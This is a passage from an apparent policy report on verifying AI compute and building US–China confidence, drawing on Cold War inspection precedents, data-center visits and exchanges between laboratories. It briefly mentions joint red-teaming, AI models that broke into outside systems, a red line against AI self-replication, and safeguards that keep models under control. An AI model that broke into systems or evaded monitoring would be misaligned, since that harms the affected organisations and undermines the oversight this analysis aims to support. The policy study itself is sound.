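On balance, a list of declared data centers is one of the more realistic proposals, because a rival can already see most of the sites it would cover, and a government gives up little by declaring a site that satellites have already found. As with notices of training runs, the list would be most useful to a rival when analysts found a large site missing from it, provided that governments had declared nearly all their ordinary sites.

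### Dispersed, hidden and overseas computing

A list that starts at 100 megawatts would miss a lot of computing. A 90-megawatt site with the same chips as Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Even the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could do it in about 18 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. Lowering the cutoff to 20 megawatts would add many more sites, most of little interest, and smaller buildings are harder to distinguish from ordinary data centers. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and may add up to a significant total. A developer could also split one training run among several smaller sites.

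Large data centers are harder to hide, because a site that consumes hundreds of megawatts has to release the heat somewhere. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could try building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment would not look out of place. Each of these would take time and leave other traces, such as excavation or a warm patch in a lake. A crash program that needed a new gigawatt site within a year would have trouble concealing it, though one that needed only 100 megawatts might succeed.

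Chip sales provide another check. If analysts know how many chips manufacturers have sold and can locate most of them, they can estimate how many are unaccounted for. Smuggling and domestic chip production weaken this method. Epoch AI's central estimate is missing 54% of the world's AI computing, so the public version of the check is still far too imprecise to rule out a secret project. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary data centers that the group has not yet cataloged.

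Overseas computing may be the largest omission for China. Chinese companies rent foreign cloud services because American export rules restrict their access to advanced chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian technology site's summary of South China Morning Post reporting, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. An American analyst who counted only cooling towers in China would badly underestimate what Chinese developers can train.

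Satellites can photograph data centers abroad, but the pictures do not show who is renting the chips. Each government would also have to report each year how much computing power its companies rent abroad. Cloud providers could confirm these figures from their billing records, if their own governments allowed it. The US government could collect much of this information itself for sites that American companies operate. China would be less able to check what American developers rent in other countries, so it would probably want the cloud providers' figures to cover customers from both countries.

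## On-site inspection and reciprocal visits to data centers

To find out what a data center is computing, a rival would need access to the building or its records. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether to allow three or seven foreign inspections a year. By 1988, each had inspectors living near one of the other's missile plants. Inspecting a data center would be harder than inspecting those plants because, unlike missiles, the programs and data inside can be copied onto a disk.

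Of the four Cold War precedents described here, only the Stockholm inspections were part of a confidence-building measure. The other three concerned treaties that limited weapons or their testing.

### Three test-ban inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers abroad could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. The inspectors would have needed to determine only whether a tremor came from a bomb, but they would have had to travel through the Soviet Union, which kept large areas closed to foreigners.

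In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again offering two or three, and he believed an American ambassador had hinted at accepting between two and four. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which the White House released in January 1963, Kennedy replied that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten, which was fewer than the 12 to 20 Washington had wanted before. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while the inspectors travelled, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. He conceded that a tremor might occur beside a secret military site, but said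 only that the two sides could work something out.

Officials met ten times that January. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks says they exchanged a good deal of technical information, including a Soviet list of 73 seismic stations. The Soviet side broke off the talks on the 31st. Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections in February. In April it and Britain reportedly proposed about 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Khrushchev withdrew his offer again in July. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they needed no inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

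The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Compromising on five might not have helped much, because Khrushchev had told Kennedy that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered it only for the sake of an agreement.

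### Stockholm inspections without a right of refusal

In September 1986, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory, the Los Angeles Times reported. The inspections were part of the Stockholm agreement on military exercises. A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. According to the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the host had to agree within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspecting state had to give its reasons, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing them.

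An inspection team of up to four people could split into two groups and had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. They brought their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and their government sent a report to all the other participating states. The host sent escorts and could keep the team out of defense installations, ships and military vehicles. But it had to keep the closed areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide an exercise it should have announced. This was a form of managed access, since the limits protected secrets that had nothing to do with the exercise.

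The United States made the first inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The visits soon became routine. An East German news report held by DTIC, a Pentagon archive, describes four West German officers inspecting Soviet and East German troops from 12 to 14 August 1988. Inspectors could see whether an exercise had roughly the announced size and character, but not what its commanders intended to do next.

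Under the Stockholm agreement, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, about the number Khrushchev had offered in the 1963 test ban talks. NATO could probably accept so few because missing a military exercise would matter much less than missing a series of nuclear tests. The same reasoning favors starting AI data center visits as a confidence-building measure, since a few visits may be enough when they aren't used to verify a limit.

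### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union had still not ratified it in 1987 because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The United States preferred CORRTEX, a method that required foreigners to work right beside a nuclear weapon. *Test ban compliance*, a 1987 article in *Science*, explains that engineers buried a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the one holding the bomb. The shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable, and the speed at which this happened gave an estimate of the yield.

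The two governments tried out their methods together. They exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September, and both teams measured each explosion on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. An American official told reporters that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*.

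The visitors learned the yield of one explosion and how well the other side's instruments worked, and the hosts had to keep them from learning much else. National Archives records of the experiment mention an "anti-intrusiveness device", presumably meant to keep the measuring equipment from collecting other information about the bomb.

The White House announced that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). This verdict was predictable because the White House already favored the method, but the two sides later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measurements. Those contacts grew into longer exchanges between the weapons laboratories.

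### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

In July 1988, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city with a missile assembly plant, and Soviet inspectors began watching a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for as long as 13 years. They could monitor the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside the plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the US inspection agency's official history.

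The plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. Both missiles left by rail in similar canisters. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on an SS-25, so the Americans installed an X-ray system called CargoScan, which could measure a missile through its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look inside its opened canister.

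The Utah plant is the closer precedent for AI because a private company, Hercules, owned it and was still making rocket motors there. According to the history in the Federation of American Scientists archive, Hercules trained its employees in security, and workers built two miles of double fence around the monitored area. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Soviet inspectors could examine only those carrying a missile stage or cargo above an agreed size, and American escorts accompanied them everywhere to make sure the inspectors did what they had to, "but no more".

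CargoScan caused the worst dispute. In February 1990 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans start using it, objecting to how they would store its magnetic tapes, among other things. In March the two sides argued for more than a week over one railcar, and then two others left without being scanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and by the end of the month the Americans were scanning missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Jesse Helms and other American opponents of the treaty had already cited delays to CargoScan as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015).

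### Three levels of data-center visit

A visit to a data center could be limited to an escorted tour, or it could also include a count of the chips and the links between them, or access to records of the computations run on the chips.

| | Escorted tour | Count against a declaration | Sealed logs or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Is this a data center of about the declared size? | Does it hold the declared chips, and how many could work on one training run? | Did the chips do the work described in the notice? |
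| **Secrets at risk** | Layout and security arrangements | Chip types and suppliers, network design | Timing and size of experiments, and possibly the model itself |
| **Available in 2026** | Escorts, agreed cameras | Serial numbers, seals, random sampling | Tamper-evident logs, attestation on some leading chips |
| **Still research** | Very little | Proof that a finished chip has no hidden functions | Protection against a state that owns the machines, network monitors for whole sites |

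An escorted tour could quickly settle some questions that satellite analysts cannot. For example, a visitor to Horinger in Inner Mongolia could walk into the northern buildings and see whether they really lacked AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers it very unlikely that inspectors relying on their own senses would learn highly sensitive information in a data center. They would see the building, the equipment and how it is connected, which is what they came to see. The risk rises if military hardware is nearby, so the report advises governments to keep AI chips away from it.

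The host would first have to provide a list of its equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a confidential list of chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling, based on the itemized lists of nuclear material that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Krawec considers this unlikely soon because it would require a central body with the power to demand the lists. But two governments could do this without such a body. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

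Checking every item at a very large site would take too long. If each rack holds 72 chips, as in one common Nvidia design, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis fill about 6,100 racks. Two pairs of inspectors who split the racks between them and spent two minutes on each would need about 100 hours, twice what the Stockholm agreement allowed for an inspection.

They could check a random sample of racks instead. If a share *f* of the racks does not match the declaration, the chance that *n* randomly chosen racks all match is

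(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. So if all 300 racks match, the inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the racks in the building fail to match. Checking the 300 takes about five hours. But 1% of Colossus 2 is about 4,400 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months at the rate assumed earlier for that site. The inspectors also learn nothing about other buildings from the sample.

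The inspectors would also trace network cables, because chips that train one model together usually need much faster links than chips that answer customers separately. A hall of 50,000 tightly linked chips can therefore handle a larger training run than five poorly connected halls of 10,000. Cabling will become a less useful clue as developers get better at training across distant sites. The Oxford report assumes they will do this with little loss of efficiency.

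Counting chips would add to China's worries about export controls, since American inspectors might find Nvidia chips in a Huawei building. The two governments could agree to record each chip's computing speed and leave out the maker, but an inspector who saw the label would still know who made the chip.

Governments could start with cryptographic commitments, in which a computer turns a log file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the file's contents. A data center's owner could send the rival a code for each day's log. A year later, when the logs were less sensitive, inspectors could choose a few days, read those logs in a closed room and check them against the codes. The software for this is mature. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since the owner sent the code, although the owner could have written a false log before sending it.

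An **attestation** is a tamper-resistant record, produced by hardware or software, of what a computer has done. In one common form, a chip contains a secret key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to extract, and uses the key to sign a description of the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Some leading AI chips already have this feature as part of "confidential computing", which lets customers process private data on rented machines. A signed record could show that a training run used an agreed program for counting operations, without revealing the model.

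Confidential computing can protect a customer from snooping by a cloud company, but it is much harder to protect the record from a state that holds the chips and can spend months attacking them. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides would inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Even this would leave doubts about the chips, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. As a result, Beijing might distrust a signature from an Nvidia chip, as Washington might distrust one from a Huawei chip.

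For this reason the Oxford report also proposes separate monitoring devices on the network cables. These devices need not be as fast as AI chips, so older factories could make them, perhaps with experts from both countries watching. A passive optical splitter can copy the light in a cable without connecting the two sides' electronics. The monitors would send out only commitments to the traffic. Computers in a neutral data center, which both governments would have helped build and guard, would check the underlying data. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months, but say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still unknown.

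In one assessment, states could not verify compliance with rules about data-center computing in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort. Wasil and colleagues likewise think inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to detect a prohibited training run. On present evidence, governments could start tours and counts as soon as they agreed on terms, and could begin exchanging commitments to logs. They should treat attestation as an experiment for now.

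Inspectors qualified to read the logs would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Companies would be most reluctant to show their logs to the people best able to interpret them, since those people could go to work for a competitor.

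### Daley's feedback loop

More intrusive visits give more assurance but also expose more secrets, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe as one between transparency and security. Daley argues that in AI this trade-off can create a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave its rival in doubt, so the rival asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Domestic opponents can accelerate the loop by treating every remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed, much as Helms did with CargoScan.

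Better technology does not necessarily help. A series of signed totals, each harmless by itself, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the records and analyze them years later with better AI. Since the host cannot know what that analysis will find, it has reason to assume the worst and share less.

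Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the compliance signal from everything else. The host must be able to answer the agreed question without handing over the surrounding data, and to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relied on the system, testers would measure how much information it leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other information.

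CargoScan was a crude attempt to limit what inspectors learned. The Americans needed to know only whether a missile had the dimensions of an SS-20, and the Soviet complaint about magnetic tapes was partly about what data would be kept. For a data center, a device might report only whether a run had stayed within 10% of the total in its notice. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 12 monthly answers carry at most 12 bits, while a full log might reveal the laboratory's whole schedule. But even one bit can help a rival planning sabotage if it reveals whether a large run is under way today.

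No one has yet tested the approach under realistic conditions. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but that work did not show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. The method also cannot control what additional information spies and satellites provide, or determine how much doubt Washington and Beijing should accept. Daley expects the method to slow the loop but not stop it.

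A confidence-building measure can tolerate more doubt than a ban on undeclared training runs. If an escorted tour makes a declaration somewhat more believable, the two governments can forgo further checks. Writing this into the agreement would help prevent anyone from later calling the absence of logs a broken promise.

### Missile plants and racks of chips

At Votkinsk, inspectors were looking for an object of known size that had to leave through a gate they were watching. A data center has nothing comparable, because the same chips can do many kinds of work. According to Harack and colleagues, analysts with detailed data on how hardware is used have trouble telling one kind of work from another, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

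A host can also change a data center's work before visitors arrive or as soon as they leave. Under the Stockholm timetable, a host could take 36 hours to let inspectors in, and Colossus 2 could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours.

Monitoring what leaves a data center would not help much either, because models are easy to copy. A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a disk the size of a playing card. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take 80 seconds. An inspector might confirm that a company had deleted a model from one site without knowing how many copies existed elsewhere.

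Inspection is further complicated when a data center's owner and tenants are different companies. Hercules controlled its plant and depended on government contracts, so Washington had a good deal of influence over it. At a shared site like Colossus 2, a contract may forbid the owner to show a tenant's work to anyone. If the tenant uses confidential computing, the owner may not be able to see what is running. The tenant would have to agree to any visit that went beyond counting the chips.

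Visits to the foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent would also need the host country's consent, and the same building may hold confidential work for customers from a dozen other countries. A practical agreement could start with sites that a single company owns and uses in its home country. This would leave out a lot of Chinese computing, so American officials would need to remember that they had seen only a small part of it.

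Secret military sites are the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers built in shipping containers, which both sides could inspect before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location with monitoring devices still attached. Until someone shows that this works, visits will mostly cover the sites that worry a rival least.

### Useful habits and false assurance

Visits that verify little can still be useful if they give officials and engineers practice in dealing with each other. At Magna, the American and Soviet team leaders met every week and settled minor problems before they reached Washington or Moscow, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists. The CargoScan dispute did reach the capitals, but the two governments already had people at the plant who knew the equipment and one another, and they resolved it within a month. None of this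 required much trust. An American inspector at Votkinsk described his attitude in the first year as "Everything is suspect", according to the Federation's account.

However, the evidence for such habits comes mostly from participants, and from a time when Soviet-American relations were improving anyway. In 1963 the two sides held ten meetings in a month and made no progress, so regular contact is clearly not enough if leaders don't want an agreement.

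Inspections also risk giving false assurance. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear material at Iraq's Tuwaitha complex and found it all in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The inspectors were right about the declared material, which was all they were allowed to check, but some governments took their findings as broader assurance about Iraq's nuclear activities.

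The earlier example, in which an unexplained cluster raised the estimated chance of a crash program to 31%, shows how large that error can be. Suppose a visit to the site finds nothing wrong. If 90% of innocent programs would pass such a visit and 60% of crash programs would too, because they could do the secret work elsewhere or on another day, the chance falls to 23%. An analyst who thinks that only 10% of crash programs could pass would put it at 5%. The visit provides useful evidence in either case, but the second analyst is too reassured by it.

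Inspectors could reduce this risk by listing in every report what they did not see, including the buildings they could not enter and the hours their records did not cover. The agencies that use the reports could ask a separate team how a crash program could have stayed hidden during the same visit.

A joint experiment would provide better data. Daley recommends testing possible monitoring systems together before negotiating positions harden. He notes that scientists spent two decades developing the methods later used for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, and he wants much shorter cycles for AI. Following the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each country could train a small model from public code and public data while both teams estimated the size of the run from power meters, network monitors and logs. In some trials the host would secretly run a second job to see whether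 the visitors noticed.

Such a test would expose very little, because neither the model nor the data would be secret. It would also be much cheaper than the explosion in Nevada, which cost $25 million. Renting a thousand chips for a week would cost about $340,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and at the rate used earlier they would perform about 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

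## Scientific exchanges between weapons laboratories and contacts between AI labs

Scientists from rival countries have sometimes kept talking when their governments agreed on little. These contacts can correct each side's mistaken ideas about the other's work, but they also give both a chance to collect intelligence. Suspicion of spying ended the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in 1999, and they have never recovered. American and Chinese AI labs have much weaker contacts and face similar suspicions.

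### Pugwash

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They included Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist. They spoke as private individuals, although the Soviet government decided which of its citizens could go. They could discuss almost any question of arms policy as long as they revealed no secrets. Later meetings followed the same pattern.

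At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed seismic stations that would record tremors automatically, so that fewer foreign inspectors would need to visit. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three of these "black boxes" on Soviet territory. The negotiators still disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or seven, but the stations gave them a new option to discuss. American participants also spent years trying to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. The two governments limited such defenses in 1972, but both also wanted to save money, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed.

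Pugwash has outlived the Cold War, partly because it requires little of governments. Chinese scientists stopped attending in 1960 and stayed away for 25 years. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that by 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, knew many of the leading Americans in Pugwash.

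### The US–Russian laboratory program

American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed and left thousands of nuclear weapons in a complex that could barely pay its staff. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with colleagues from the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, some of whom they had met through the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. They did basic research together and improved security and accounting for nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*.

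Hecker (2023) points out in *Epilogue* that the disasters Western governments feared never happened. Nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, and the complex had no serious nuclear accidents. Hecker is not a neutral judge, and Russia's own guards deserve some of the credit, but the program dealt with dangers that both governments could see.

The program lasted about two decades. In early 2014, during the dispute over Crimea, the US Energy Department slowed several projects that would have sent American and Russian scientists to each other's laboratories, the Pulitzer Center reported. Russia ended cooperation on nuclear material security that December and an agreement on joint nuclear research in autumn 2016, according to Hecker (2016). By then it needed American money much less than it had in 1992.

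### The US–China laboratory exchanges

Contacts with China began with basic physics in the 1970s and soon extended beyond it. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyze. Five more Americans visited in 1990, and Hecker writes that three of them had ties to American intelligence analysis. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests.

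The formal program grew out of a State Department request in July 1994. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is an account by the manager of Sandia's China programs. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons, and a civilian nuclear institute also took part. Scientists could discuss how to protect nuclear material, verify a test ban and control exports. Hecker had wanted to include shock-wave physics and weapons safety, but the State Department kept the topics narrow. Officials from six American agencies and White House offices supervised the work.

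In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons experts help a government control nuclear exports. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. China issued new export rules that week, so the workshop can't have caused them, but it may have helped the people who had to apply them. In mid-1998, the two sides spent a week outside Beijing showing Chinese officials how sensors, alarms and accounting software could protect nuclear material.

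In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining to help test-ban monitors interpret their data. According to Prindle, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the study might reveal the yields of past tests. This fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had already learned from the rocks at Lop Nur.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China held secret details of the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox investigated, and in May 1999 published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. The report said visits to the weapons laboratories had made it easier for China to approach American scientists for secrets. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) replied for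 Livermore that the laboratories had recognized this risk from the beginning and had taken precautions that the committee ignored.

The committee did fairly criticize the US government for never properly weighing the risks of scientific exchanges against the benefits. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained American secrets through espionage and had probably used them to speed up its own designs. But no one has shown that the secrets came from the exchanges. The panel thought that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation, and urged a separate assessment of them.

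Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist whom the FBI suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with giving China anything, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. Congress and several agencies discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and Beijing broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchanges, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research asked for a letter saying that past cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Hecker reports that American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Chinese colleagues told him that the general would not give way because the accusations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives now suspected them of copying their achievements.

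Some cooperation continued elsewhere. American laboratories worked with Chinese civilian agencies to secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and Hecker, working from Stanford University, ran workshops with Chinese weapons experts. CAEP also continued its exchanges with Russian weapons laboratories until at least 2020.

Hecker defends the exchanges, but he thinks that Chinese scientists mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories organized research, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself on the American model. If he is right, conversations that revealed no secrets still helped a rival build better weapons laboratories, which Cox's supporters could use as an argument against the exchanges.

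### The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop

In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) records the proposals. Its named authors came from American and British institutions, including Anthropic and Microsoft, and none lists a Chinese affiliation.

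Several of the measures would involve AI labs directly:

- **Incident sharing.** Labs would tell one another about accidents and near misses. The participants could not agree on what counts as an incident, or on why a company would report one honestly.
- **System cards.** These documents describe what a model is for, where it fails and what its testers found. Outsiders often cannot check them, and a rival has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.
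- **Joint red-teaming.** Red teams deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Working together would show each side what worries the other.
- **Shared evaluations.** Labs would exchange tests, including collections of requests that a model should refuse. American arms-export rules restrict some of the weapons-related information that such tests might contain, so many labs test with unrestricted information.
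- **Table-top exercises.** Participants act out a crisis and compare how they would respond.

The table shows how far labs and governments have taken up these ideas.

| Measure | In the United States | In China | Across the Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | California requires reports of serious incidents, and companies have published accounts of several | Companies must report cybersecurity incidents to the authorities | Mostly published accounts |
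| System cards | Routine for the leading labs' major models | Technical reports, often with less on dangerous abilities | Anyone can read the published ones |
| Joint red-teaming | Public event in 2023; OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | Seventeen companies promised in 2024 to test their own models | No publicly known exercise between companies |
| Shared evaluations | Labs publish some of their tests | Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks | Papers, code and downloadable Chinese models |
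| Table-top exercises | Common at think tanks | Little public information | Mainly a possibility for unofficial dialogues |

American and Chinese AI labs learn about each other's work almost entirely through publications, but this can still be useful. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said that Shanghai AI Lab's results were similar to his own company's. When two labs measure the same dangers and get similar results, each has less reason to suspect the other of inventing those dangers.

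Publication also helps the two sides unequally. American testers can download most Chinese models and examine them directly. The leading American companies keep their models closed and do not offer them in China, so Chinese experts must rely much more on what those companies publish about them.

### Unofficial dialogues and "police themselves"

Diplomats call talks between private experts Track 2, and talks that officials join in a private capacity Track 1.5. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on AI and security is between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington. The participants have met 14 times since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They have also compiled a glossary of AI terms, which is valuable because a word like "control" can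 mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The participants had no power to bind a company or government.

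*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) cites a count of eight unofficial US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024. Only two focused on the safety of frontier models. Most participants had a background in foreign policy or the military, and few were engineers or worked in industry. The nuclear exchanges, by contrast, had the advantage of bringing together people who built the weapons.

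An American proposal would involve the companies more directly. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese AI labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center considered this far too weak after American companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer.

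The proposal is more promising on sharing than on policing. A lab can describe how criminals misuse its models without revealing how it built them. State hackers are a much harder subject. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for cyberattacks, and a Chinese lab would have little freedom to investigate such an accusation.

### Legal and commercial barriers

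After Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, MacCarthy and Schonander advised keeping such access off the agenda of the official talks because it is now politically toxic in Washington. Anthropic could still explain its safeguards to Chinese experts without letting them use the model.

Chinese companies are accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Of the accusations made about AI, this is the most like those in the Cox Report. White House officials made it publicly after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the government issued a cybersecurity warning about distillation in September. Stopping scientists from meeting would do little to prevent distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers, but the accusation could still end the meetings, as the Cox Report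 did.

Export controls create a more immediate problem. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, though it generally exempts published information. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order even barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models. After that order, a cautious lawyer might tell an American lab to bring only published material to a meeting with Chinese scientists.

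Competition law on both sides also forbids certain agreements between rival companies. Labs can compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities with little legal risk, but an agreement to delay their next models could carry much more. The Center for American Progress notes that when Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, it asked for a "lawful" mechanism.

Travel restrictions can make it difficult even to bring the right people together. After 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel by the nuclear experts who attended Hecker's workshops, so he held most of the workshops in Beijing. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Clinton administration also restricted foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories and trips abroad by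 laboratory employees in 1998, before the Cox Report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Scientist Connected to China Leaks Is Fired*.

### An agenda for one meeting

Suppose each country sends five scientists from AI labs, a government technical expert and a lawyer to a two-day meeting on testing. Under limits proposed by Singer, the two sides can compare how they organize red teams, but they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialized knowledge, in areas like biology, that could increase the danger. The agenda below applies these limits and extends them to other topics.

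| Session | Safe to share | Only in summary | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recent AI break-ins** | Published facts, order of events, changes made since | Number and type of similar unpublished cases | Attack code, unrepaired flaws, victims' data |
| **Running a red team** | Staffing, timing, who can stop a release | Kinds of failure found, and whether the lab fixed them | Prompts that extract sensitive information |
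| **Testing for dangerous abilities** | Public tests, scoring rules, statistics | Whether a model has reached an agreed level | Biological and weapons knowledge, detailed results |
| **Keeping models under control** | Published research and code | Types of safeguard on models in internal use | Model files, training methods, details that would help someone evade monitoring |

The third session could include an experiment. Before the meeting, one American lab and one Chinese lab would test the same downloadable model on harmless programming tasks drawn at random from the same pool. If each lab uses *n* tasks and the model succeeds on a share *p* of them, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of

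√[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If two labs each run 200 tasks with a success rate of about 60%, the standard error of the difference between their results is 4.9 percentage points. A gap of less than about 10 points could easily be chance, while a gap of 20 would suggest that the labs were testing differently. They could then look for the reason together without either showing the other a secret model.

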